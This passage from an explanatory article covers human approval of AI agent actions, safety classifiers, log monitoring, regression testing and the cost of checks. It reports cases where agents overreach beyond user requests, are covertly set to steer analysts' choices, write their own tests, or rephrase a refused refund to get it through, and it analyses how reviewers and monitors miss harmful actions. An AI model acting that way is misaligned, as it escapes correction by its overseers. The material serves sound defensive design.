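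Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the volunteers had no coding to do at the same time, and they soon had reason to expect trouble because half of the requests were unsafe. A shop where one refund in 200 is harmful can't count on its reviewers being as alert.

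In the other experiment, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

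Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they often said yes. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead beyond the request.

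So fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, at least over 18 actions, which is probably too few to cause much fatigue. Yan's overreach was also milder than a dangerous command, and some participants may have been glad to have the lounge pass.

The experiments are strong evidence against frequent approval prompts that show little information, but not against approval in general, because better information clearly helped. None tested the arrangement a careful team would want, in which a responsible person sees a few well-explained requests a day and only a small share are harmful.

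### Showing the effect of the action

The four principles behind Hossain and colleagues' best screen would carry over to the refund agent. The screen would quote the shop's refund limit word for word and show the exact payment the harness is about to make. It would state the combined effect in one sentence, such as "This would refund $400 on an order that cost $60, to a card the customer did not pay with." It would also include links so the reviewer could check each fact against the order record.

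The facts shown to the approver have to come from the harness's records, since an agent that has misread an order will describe it wrongly. The harness also has to tie the approval to the payment on the screen and request approval again if the amount or the account changes. Otherwise the agent could make a payment that the person didn't approve.

A clear summary can falsely reassure the reviewer if it leaves out an important fact. This happens when the software that tracks consequences misses a violation. In a separate test, the software Hossain and colleagues used detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

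### Approving plans

A person can approve a whole plan instead of each step. They then make one decision, while they are thinking about the task. The 39% rejection rate suggests that Claude Code's users take that decision seriously.

However, an approved plan doesn't bind the agent. Several of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, and one said he didn't care what happened in between. They rarely watched the agent work. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though the agent had sometimes written the tests. A team can make a plan binding by turning it into a temporary permission rule. If a support worker approves refunds on twelve named orders, the harness can allow those refunds up to the stated amounts and block any others.

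People may also accept a plan because the agent argues well for it. In an experiment Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. The researchers had secretly told each agent which of two reasonable options to favour in each of four decisions about method. The analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without influence, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed.

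Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The analysts changed their minds, which suggests that this protects reviewers only partially. But both options in the experiment were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and an agent arguing for a plainly bad plan might persuade fewer people. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered a single task, with agents set up to push one side.

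### Reserving prompts for actions nobody can undo

Most of an agent's actions are easy to reverse, and asking a reviewer to approve them uses up the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending the reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. The result comes from a model and involved no human reviewers, but it fits the decline Anthropic measured after 50 prompts.

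In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. Vorwerck reports that a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, which nobody can unsend once a customer has read them.

For the refund agent, the harness could pay small refunds to the original card without approval, because the shop can usually recover them. Payments to a new account would require approval. A reviewer would then see a few requests a day, and the unfamiliar account would be a reason to check the payment.

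A team can deliberately make the worst actions harder to approve. For example, Anthropic lists sending code or secrets to outsiders among the actions that auto mode's classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is much harder to do by reflex than clicking "yes".

### Sending sensitive actions to a person

A classifier can also decide which actions a person should review. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack, the workplace messaging service. Zhou dropped the prototype when auto mode came out, but he still reviews Claude Code's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands with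 fixed rules, so neither a classifier nor a tired reviewer can allow them.

In a design like the prototype, a harmful action stops only if the model flags it and the person then refuses it. Suppose the model flags 90% of harmful actions. If reviewers refuse 76% of those, as Hossain's volunteers did with the best screen, the combined detection rate is

$$0.90 \times 0.76 \approx 68\%$$

If reviewers refuse only 13.6% of requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the share of harmful actions stopped falls to about 12%. Letting the model block sensitive actions on its own would stop 90%, but it would also block every harmless action it flagged by mistake, which a reviewer could have approved. Sending flagged actions to reviewers is therefore a good choice when false alarms would be disruptive, provided the reviewers are attentive and don't approve everything they are sent.

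### A second reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues suggest an additional human review for actions with serious consequences, and Amazon's cloud division required one after the Kiro interruption. As with two automatic checks, a second reviewer adds little if both make the same mistakes. That is likely if both read the same one-line prompt, or if the second sees that the first has approved. The shop can have the second reviewer start from the order record and hide the first decision until the second is made.

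The reviewer also shouldn't benefit from the approval. Mitchell and colleagues advise separating reviewers from the people who benefit and removing targets that reward speed. A support worker with a quota of closed cases has a reason to approve a refund, however well the approval screen explains it.

A person who refuses an action has to tell the agent what to do next. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a worker refuses the $400 refund because the claim looks false, the agent may treat this as an objection to the amount and request $350 instead.

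### Testing the reviewers

A team can measure its reviewers' detection rate the way Anthropic did, by planting harmful requests that can't take effect. The shop might slip a false $400 refund into the queue each week and count how many the staff refuse. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating missed items as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same.

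Such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results to judge individual staff. Staff who know they are scored on planted refunds may learn to spot them. It is safer for the shop to treat a low score as a fault in the approval step. If most staff approve a $400 refund for a $60 kettle, the prompt probably doesn't show the price, or there are too many prompts to read.

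## Monitoring and regression testing after release

Some harmful refunds will get past the fixed rules, the classifier and the person approving them. The shop can still find them afterwards if the harness has recorded what the agent did and somebody reviews the records.

Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. A permission rule blocks only the kinds of refunds its author thought of, but someone reading last week's runs might notice that the agent issues two refunds whenever a customer writes in twice about the same purchase. *Insights Generator* (2026) tests tools that search whole collections of agent runs for recurring errors and silent failures. For every pattern it reports, a tool has to state how common the pattern is and cite specific runs as evidence.

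The record also helps engineers repair the fault. An overpayment could come from a model that misread the order or from a lookup that returned the wrong price, and these need different fixes.

Monitoring can also count near misses, such as refunds blocked by the $500 limit. If the limit blocked three refunds in October and 40 in November, the shop lost no money on them, but the agent proposed far more bad refunds in November. A busier month or one persistent fraudster could explain the rise without any change in the agent, so the shop should divide the number of blocked refunds by the number proposed and read some of the blocked requests.

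### When an hour's delay matters

If the agent puts a complaint about a broken kettle in the billing queue and a monitor catches the mistake an hour later, someone moves the ticket and the customer has waited an extra hour. Checking every label before routing would prevent that wait but slow down every ticket, so monitoring is probably the better choice.

If the agent deletes the customer database, an alert an hour later still lets the shop stop taking orders and start restoring a backup. But it can't prevent the loss unless a grace period like Railway's is still running.

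Small mistakes also add up when they repeat. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday. By Wednesday, the supplier has updated the model without notice, and the figure has fallen to 71%. The team finds out from a surge in complaints. At 1,000 tickets a day, the agent would misroute 220 more tickets daily until somebody noticed.

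Monitoring can limit this kind of damage by triggering a block. Hydari and colleagues propose that when a warning signal crosses a threshold, the system should automatically reduce the agent's authority, for example by restricting it to proposing actions until the team has retested it.

### Recording actions and outcomes

The log should include each message, tool call and result, along with the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy, so that engineers can work out which combination failed.

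Recording takes little time. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, measured 23 microseconds per entry, less than 0.01% of a 300-millisecond model call. Storage also costs little. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports storing 166 hours of high-resolution screen recordings in 11.1 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost about 22 cents a month, and text logs usually need less space than video.

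Protecting the logs may cost more than storing them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in actual use, found that 69% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. A full log is a second copy of that data, which the team has to secure and eventually delete.

The log also needs evidence of the outcome from a source other than the agent, because the model that writes "I've refunded your $60" may have misread the order or overlooked a failed payment.

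The harness can confirm the refund independently by checking with the payment provider that exactly one $60 payment went to the original card. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, similarly counts an external action only if there is an accepted delivery receipt. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that another test, τ-bench, grades customer-service agents by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one. That comparison can also reveal changes nobody asked for, such as a new delivery address on an otherwise correct refund.

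A live shop has no correct final database to compare its own with. The provider's record proves that the shop paid $60, but not that the customer deserved it. The shop may not discover a mistaken payment until the supposedly broken kettle comes back in working order. Pan and colleagues describe a similar delay for an insurance agent, whose developers get feedback through financial losses or late approvals for patients.

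### Choosing which runs to read

A program can scan every log for known problems, such as a refund larger than the price paid. It can also look for unusual runs. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) does this after the run has finished, so the agent doesn't have to wait. One of its measures is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

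If refunds take 8 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of 3, a refund that takes 20 calls has a z-score of 4. No rule forbids 20 calls, but somebody should find out why the agent needed them. Comparing each run with the average misses a fault that affects every run equally, because the average shifts too, so the shop should also compare this week's average with earlier ones.

A model can judge the content of each run. Pisupati and colleagues had open-weight models flag errors in customer-service and coding runs, then asked three experienced data scientists to assess the flags. In roughly 88% of cases, the reviewers agreed with the best model about where the error was, but they accepted its explanation in only about 65%. They read only runs that a model had flagged, so these figures don't measure how many errors the models missed.

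To estimate misses, someone has to read a sample of unflagged runs, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 runs. A reviewer reads 50 flagged runs and finds 20 bad ones, then reads 50 unflagged runs and finds one. In total, 21% of the runs the reviewer read were bad, but flagged runs make up only 5% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its share gives a much lower estimate for all runs:

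$$0.05 \times 40\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 3.9\%$$

On these figures, about 200 flagged runs and 190 unflagged runs are bad, so the monitor misses nearly half of the bad runs. The 190 is very uncertain because it is based on one bad run in a sample of 50, and the true rate among unflagged runs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 11%. The shop would learn more by spending extra review time on unflagged runs.

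Random samples also often miss rare failures. If 50 of 10,000 refunds are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. Random sampling therefore suits routine refunds better than payments to new accounts, which a person should already be approving.

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and all those that used a model judge also had people review its work. The judge scored its confidence in each output. Experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and the teams also checked a sample of the high-confidence ones.

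### Alerts and the people who read them

Only urgent flags justify interrupting somebody, and the rest can wait in a queue for the next working day. Employees who get frequent alerts start to ignore even the real ones, according to Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*. Frequent approval prompts have much the same effect.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that an alert include what is at stake, a question the reader can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation, and the reason the system can't decide. For the shop, an alert might read: "The agent refunded $400 on a $60 order. Should we cancel the payment or let it stand? We recommend canceling it, but the customer mentions a second order that we can't find."

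Investigating even a well-written alert can take a long time. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers who could see a model's assessment spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial agent. Pisupati and colleagues' reviewers averaged about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 per coding run. At that pace, someone reviewing for six hours a day could read 18 customer-service runs or 12 coding runs.

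Security teams handle more alerts, and their costs are better documented. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an American security analyst at $59 to $101 an hour, including benefits. It models a large company with 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 need a person's attention. It estimates that those 208 would take 69 hours of work, or about 20 minutes each, and cost about $4,800 a day, or $23 each. The researchers based the times on their own experience and had senior practitioners review them, but the times are close to the 10 to 20 minutes per serious alert that analysts needed in *SherAgent* (2026).

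A real incident takes far longer to handle than a false alarm. Google's *Being On-Call* estimates that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing it up, and concludes that an engineer can handle at most two in a 12-hour shift. This estimate is based on conventional online services, and an agent's variable behaviour could make the cause harder to find.

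Automatic scoring costs much less than human review. Suppose a refund takes 20 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the record, and a judge model costs $1 per million tokens it reads. Reading each finished run once would cost two cents, or $200 a month for 10,000 refunds. Pisupati and colleagues' judges assessed each step separately, with everything before it as context. Here, that would take 210,000 tokens per run and raise the monthly cost to $2,100, before any discount for repeated text. Having a person spend 20 minutes on every refund, at $59 an hour, would cost nearly $200,000 a month.

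The team also has to pay for checking the judge and maintaining the monitors. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that labelling one collection of agent runs cost $38 per run, even at $20 an hour, because four rounds of verification followed the first reading. At Google, a team of 10 to 12 engineers responsible for a service typically has one or two people assigned mainly to monitoring.

### Turning a failure into a test

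When a reviewer finds a $400 refund for a $60 kettle, the team can turn the case into a regression test, which checks that a later change hasn't brought back an old fault or created a new one.

The first difficulty is deciding what went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science graduate students looked for the step that caused each run to fail. When two of them examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. People can therefore agree on a test more easily if it specifies the right outcome, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, rather than a particular wrong step.

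Chawla and Koul's method replays part of the recorded run and executes the rest with new code. For the kettle, it could work like this:

1. The test takes the customer's message, the order lookup and the model's request for $400 from the record.
2. It sends that request through the current version of the payment checks, with a mock payment tool behind them.
3. If the checks let the $400 through, the test fails. If a new rule blocks it, the test passes.

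This test reuses the model's recorded reply, so it doesn't need to call the model. Chawla and Koul tried their method on six recorded failures with simulated model calls. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code and after harmless changes.

But a replay can't show how a new model would respond to the complaint, so the team has to run the agent again from the customer's message, using a copy of the shop's systems. The wording and the order of steps may differ each time, which is why *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests testing properties that should hold in every run. In the kettle case, the agent must make no more than one payment, send it to the original card and keep it to $60 or less.

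### When to run the tests again

A passing result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and policy that the team tested. A new model may issue refunds more readily under the same "may refund" wording. An updated payment tool may take amounts in cents instead of dollars, so a request for 60 pays the customer 60 cents. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, some of the expected answers become wrong, and the team has to correct them before running the tests.

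*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. These changes can be frequent, as 70% of the engineers surveyed in *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) said they updated their prompts at least monthly.

A fixed test set can also miss a fault it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the prompt in April 2026, telling the model to write less between tool calls and in its final answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained about declining quality, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days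 after releasing it.

Another fault repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. People outside the company can also use logs to investigate. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

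Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also releases changes gradually if they might make the model less capable, so that live use can reveal problems before they reach all users.

### Why one successful run proves little

An agent that gets a case wrong 20% of the time will pass a single test of it 80% of the time. Even five runs would all succeed about a third of the time:

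$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

*AgentAssay* counts a drop in performance as a regression only if it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Small drops take many more runs to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 93% to 71% at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 47 independent runs of each version. For a drop from 93% to 90%, it needs about 1,350. A team that runs 100 test cases once after each prompt change will catch a severe drop but will usually miss a small one.

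*CASPER* (2026) judges regressions by groups of related test cases, because one failure may be chance and an overall average can hide a serious local problem. For example, if gift orders make up 5% of the tests and their success rate falls from 90% to 30%, the overall rate falls by only three points, but a few dozen runs of the gift-order tests are enough to detect the drop.

### What teams do in practice

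Pan and colleagues received 306 survey responses and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use, and each question had fewer answers than that. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% used human review, 52% a model judge and 42% fixed rules. Pan and colleagues call human review the primary method, but respondents could choose several, so the percentages don't show which method they relied on most.

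Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a prepared set of tasks with expected results). They used customer feedback, production monitoring or comparisons between live versions instead. Many participants came from the researchers' own networks and events, so the results describe experienced teams better than the industry as a whole.

Two newer surveys are larger, but both come from companies with products to sell. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, from late 2025, found that 89% of organisations had some way to observe their agents' behaviour. Only 52.4% ran tests on prepared cases and 37.3% evaluated live runs, so many were apparently collecting logs without scoring them. The 52.4% figure is close to that of Dai and colleagues, who found evaluations in half of open-source projects.

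Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* covers May and June 2026. Among respondents using agents, 90% let them change data, up from 52% a year earlier, and 25% gave them full autonomy. Respondents could name up to three things they monitored most closely in production. Quality came first at 56% and cost second at 48%, while 16% chose failed tool calls and 15% chose safety or policy. Some of the other 85% probably monitor safety too, but less closely. Yaron (2026) reports in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* that the most common way to evaluate output was still a "vibe" review, in which someone looks at the results and decides whether they seem good.

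## Whether a check is worth its cost

A check is worth having if it prevents losses larger than its cost. A team can estimate when that happens even without knowing how often its agent does harm.

### The net benefit of one check

Suppose a check examines every tool call before it runs. Six quantities decide whether it pays:

- $p$, the share of calls that are harmful
- $d$, the detection rate
- $L$, the average loss when a harmful call goes through
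- $c$, the cost of running the check on one call, including any delay
- $f$, the false alarm rate
- $a$, the average cost of one false alarm

A call is harmful with probability $p$, and the check then stops it with probability $d$ and saves $L$. The average saving is therefore $pdL$ per call. The team pays $c$ on every call. It also pays $a$ whenever the check stops a harmless call, which happens with probability $(1-p)f$. The net benefit per call is

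$$B = p\,d\,L - c - (1-p)\,f\,a$$

Harmful calls that the check misses don't appear in the formula, because the team would have suffered those losses without the check too.

Setting $B$ to zero and solving for $p$ gives the break-even rate of harmful calls:

$$p^* = \frac{c + f a}{d L + f a} \approx \frac{c + f a}{d L}$$

The approximation works because a false alarm usually costs far less than a harmful call. The break-even rate is the cost of the check per call divided by the loss it prevents per harmful call. The check is worth its cost if harmful calls are more common than that.

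The formula leaves out the fixed costs of building and maintaining the check, which the team has to subtract from the monthly total. It also assumes that no other checks are running. If others are, $d$ should count only the harmful calls they would miss.

### An illustrative month

Suppose a software company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a month, and a harmful call that goes through costs $20,000 on average. The company is considering a classifier that costs $0.002 per call, and each false alarm costs $2. These prices are illustrative, but the detection rates, 89% for the classifier and 13.6% for people, come from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. The classifier's 0.4% false alarm rate comes from Anthropic's test on its employees' tool calls.

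The classifier costs $200 a month to run and produces about 400 false alarms, which cost another $800. It saves an average of $17,800 for each harmful call the agents attempt. It therefore breaks even at 0.056 harmful calls a month, or one every 18 months.

Having a person approve every call costs $50,000 a month, at $0.50 per call for 30 seconds of work by somebody who costs $60 an hour. With a detection rate of 13.6%, approval saves only $2,720 on average per harmful call, so the agents would have to attempt about 18 harmful calls a month for it to break even. A company with agents that dangerous should probably switch them off.

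The company could instead ask for approval on only the riskiest 1% of calls.

| Check | Monthly cost | Saved per harmful call | Harmful calls needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every call | $1,000 | $17,800 | One every 18 months |
| Person approves every call | $50,000 | $2,720 | 18 a month |
| Person approves the riskiest 1% | $500 | $2,720 | One every 5 months |

The last row assumes that all the harm lies in that 1%. If only half of it does, the check breaks even at one harmful call about every 12 weeks. But people may pay more attention to ten requests than to a thousand. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers who saw the best approval screen refused 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of harmless ones. With those rates, and the 33 seconds they took per decision, requiring approval for the riskiest 1% of calls would cost about $840 a month and break even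 at one harmful call every 18 months, much like the classifier. Those volunteers knew that many requests were unsafe, though, so a real team should expect a smaller benefit.

A check's value also depends on which checks the team already has. If the company already has the classifier, universal approval would raise detection by only 0.6 percentage points, the gain found in Anthropic's experiment. That gain is worth $114 per harmful call, so universal approval would need about 440 harmful calls a month to cover its cost. Adding the classifier to universal approval would still cover its cost with one harmful call every 15 months, because the classifier caught so many of the harmful calls that people had approved.

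### How the inputs change the answer

False alarms account for $800 of the classifier's $1,000 monthly cost, so their rate and cost matter more here than the price of running the model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested checks on robots controlled by language models, measured false alarm rates from 2.7% to 26.8% among its text-only versions. One product, Llama Guard, raised false alarms 2.7% of the time when it checked what the robot perceived and 18.4% when it checked the robot's plan, perhaps because a detailed plan contains words that look dangerous out of context. At a 2.7% rate, the classifier in the example would cost about $5,600 a month and would have to stop one harmful call every three months to be worth its cost. At 26.8%, it would cost about $54,000 a month and would have to stop three harmful calls a month.

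The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent usually finds another way after one retry, which may cost a few cents. If a person has to investigate for 20 minutes at $60 an hour, each alarm costs $20, and the classifier's monthly cost rises to $8,200.

Lost work is easier to overlook than added expense. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent and raised the average cost of a run only from $0.158 to $0.162. But in 55 of 300 runs, the agent left harmless work undone after a guardrail intervened. This can happen even after a correct block, so a team should count abandoned work whether or not the block was correct.

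Running costs can also differ by orders of magnitude between checks. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compared a second model that read the agent's written reasoning with a simple calculation on the agent's internal state. The calculation took 9 to 19 microseconds per action, while the second model took 33 seconds per call and used at least four times as much computing as the agent's own turn. At 33 seconds each, 100,000 calls take about 917 hours. The delay costs little if the agent works overnight with nobody waiting, but about $55,000 if an engineer who costs $60 an hour waits for every call. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

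A team can use the same reasoning to choose how strict a classifier should be. Suppose a stricter setting raises the detection rate by $\Delta d$ and the false alarm rate by $\Delta f$. It is worth choosing if

$$p\,\Delta d\,L > (1-p)\,\Delta f\,a$$

In Claude Code's classifier, adding the reasoning stage to the fast filter lowered the detection rate from 93.4% to 83% and the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. In the example, the reasoning stage saves $16,200 a month by avoiding 8,100 false alarms, but adds $2,080 to the expected loss from each harmful call. Leaving aside what the stage costs to run, it is worth having unless the agents attempt more than about eight harmful calls a month. If the average loss were $2 million instead of $20,000, the fast filter alone would be the better choice even at one harmful call a year. These thresholds are rough because the detection rates come from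 only 52 cases.

### How much review an agent needs

A team may also want to know how much of an agent's work people should review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for finding the cheapest amount. They work mostly at Scale AI, a company that provides data and evaluations for AI, which published the method in September 2026. READY stands for "Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment", and in its simplest form it works like this:

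1. Run the agent on representative cases. For each one, record whether the result was right and how confident the agent said it was.
2. Using half of the cases, look for the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen reliability target. The policy here is a confidence threshold. The team accepts results above the threshold and sends the rest to a person.
3. Freeze the policy and test it on the other half. It qualifies only if a cautious estimate of its reliability, the lower 95% confidence bound, also meets the target.

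The reliability $R$ of the agent and reviewers together is

$$R = (1-r)\,s + r\,h$$

where $r$ is the share of cases that people review, $s$ is the agent's success rate on the cases they don't review, and $h$ is the reviewers' success rate on the cases they do.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. Each case was a question about a patient's record, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, give a verdict, and state how confident it was.

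Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula above, Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases it handled without review, and GPT-5.4 in about 78%. If each review cost $50, choosing GPT-5.4 would add $4,800 per 1,000 cases, a difference that a team comparing only accuracy scores would miss.

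Testing on unseen cases also changed some decisions. The policy chosen for another model, GLM-5.2, sent only 10.9% of cases to review. Its estimated reliability on the unseen half was 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because the cautious estimate was 72.5%. To make such failures less likely, Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points above the target when they chose each threshold. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies then qualified, compared with 46% without the margin.

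The review share at a single target can still mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed a review share of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. None of Qwen's stated confidence levels put the threshold close to the target, so its policy exceeded the target reliability and required extra review to do so. Overshooting doesn't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 reached a higher reliability with less review.

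### Fallible reviewers

No clinician reviewed any of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and then repeated the analysis with other assumptions:

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |

The two systems are almost equal when reviewers are perfect. Weaker reviewers correct fewer mistakes per review, so the team needs more reviews, and an agent with uninformative confidence becomes much more expensive. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, no policy in this study can exceed 90% accuracy, because the agents were less accurate than that even on the cases they were most confident about.

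The assumption is probably generous. People receive the cases that the agent was least sure about, which may be hard for them too, and they may become less accurate as they review more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 50 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent this reviewer 72% of actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when it sent everything. A team should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy at the workload they will have.

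If reviewers are less accurate than the agent on the cases they receive, reviewing those cases makes the results worse. READY can report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy still qualifies, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5's policy and 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. A hospital could test its clinicians on cases with known answers and compare their accuracy with the minimum for its policy.

### The stochastic tax per transaction

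Once checks are running, a team needs to know whether their cost is growing. Hydari and colleagues calculate the stochastic tax by adding eight recurring costs over a period and dividing by the number of completed transactions, $N$:

$$\overline{ST} = \frac{C_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{monitor}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{escalate}} + C_{\text{revalidate}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{token}} + C_{\text{security}}}{N}$$

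The cost terms cover evaluation, monitoring, retries and repairs, cases escalated to staff, retesting after changes, delay, model usage, and the upkeep of security measures and guardrails. Most of these figures can come from logs and invoices. If the online shop's agent completes 10,000 refunds a month and escalates 3% of them to staff at $4 each, escalation costs $1,200 a month, or 12 cents per refund. Hydari and colleagues count only delay beyond a target, and they warn that an average can hide the slowest cases.

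Tracking this figure on a dashboard can keep a rising total from misleading managers. In the paper's invented supplier-payments example, the monthly cost of controlling a well-maintained agent rises from $1,810 to $7,520 as its volume grows from 1,000 to 10,000 payments a month. A manager who saw only those totals might conclude that the agent was becoming harder to control. But the cost per payment falls from $1.81 to $0.75, because fixed costs such as maintaining the tests are spread over more payments. For an agent with heavy technical debt, the cost per payment is higher at both volumes, falling from $2.63 to $1.08.

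Without technical debt, each payment in the breakdown would still cost 69 cents, including about 23 cents for model usage, 16 for escalation, and 4 for security and guardrails. A company with similar costs would save very little by cutting guardrails, but each company has to check whether its own costs are similar.

The stochastic tax includes the cost of checks but not the losses they prevent. If the shop switched off its classifier, the tax would fall that month, and any extra fraud would appear in another department's accounts. A dashboard should therefore show losses and blocked actions next to the tax. Hydari and colleagues also caution against treating every escalation as a failure, because the team may have wanted doubtful cases to go to a person.

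### What safer autonomy is worth

A good check can also let a team give its agent more freedom. An agent that needs a person's permission overnight may have to wait until morning. Anthropic reports that Nuro, the self-driving company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have finished code changes ready for review by morning. It also reports that, among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

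That figure doesn't prove that auto mode caused the increase. When Anthropic published it in August 2026, auto mode was about to become the default on Team plans and was still optional on Enterprise plans, so many of these users had chosen it. People who already relied heavily on Claude Code, or whose work suited long unattended tasks, would have been more likely to choose it. Anthropic doesn't describe the comparison group or say how it adjusted for such differences. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, and a developer can produce more by splitting the same work into smaller ones. A company could get better evidence by switching randomly chosen teams to auto mode first and counting the changes still in use a month later.

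Even a much smaller effect could justify the classifier. Suppose ten engineers cost $15,000 a month each and produce work worth at least that much. If auto mode raised their output by 2.5%, a tenth of the reported difference, the gain would be at least $3,750 a month. That exceeds the classifier's $1,000 cost in the earlier example, even if the classifier prevented no harm.

The classifier saves time only for teams that would otherwise approve actions by hand. A team that runs its agent without any check would get no faster by adding one, and would have to justify the classifier by the losses it prevents. If a team counts the $50,000 of approval time the classifier saves, it can't also count the extra code that engineers wrote in that time, because that would count the same hours twice.

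### Unknown probabilities and invented precision

These calculations all depend on $p$, which nobody knows. A team can't count harmful actions that haven't happened yet, and last year's rate may not apply to this year's model. The net benefit can look precise to the nearest dollar even when every input is a guess.

The break-even rate avoids some of this difficulty, because the team only has to judge whether the true rate is likely to be higher or lower. The team may not know whether its agents will attempt a harmful action twice a year or twice a month, but either rate justifies a classifier that breaks even at one attempt every 18 months.

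Some comparisons don't depend on $p$. In the example, the classifier costs less than universal approval and catches more harmful actions. If those rates hold for the company's own agents, the classifier is better however common or expensive harmful actions are.

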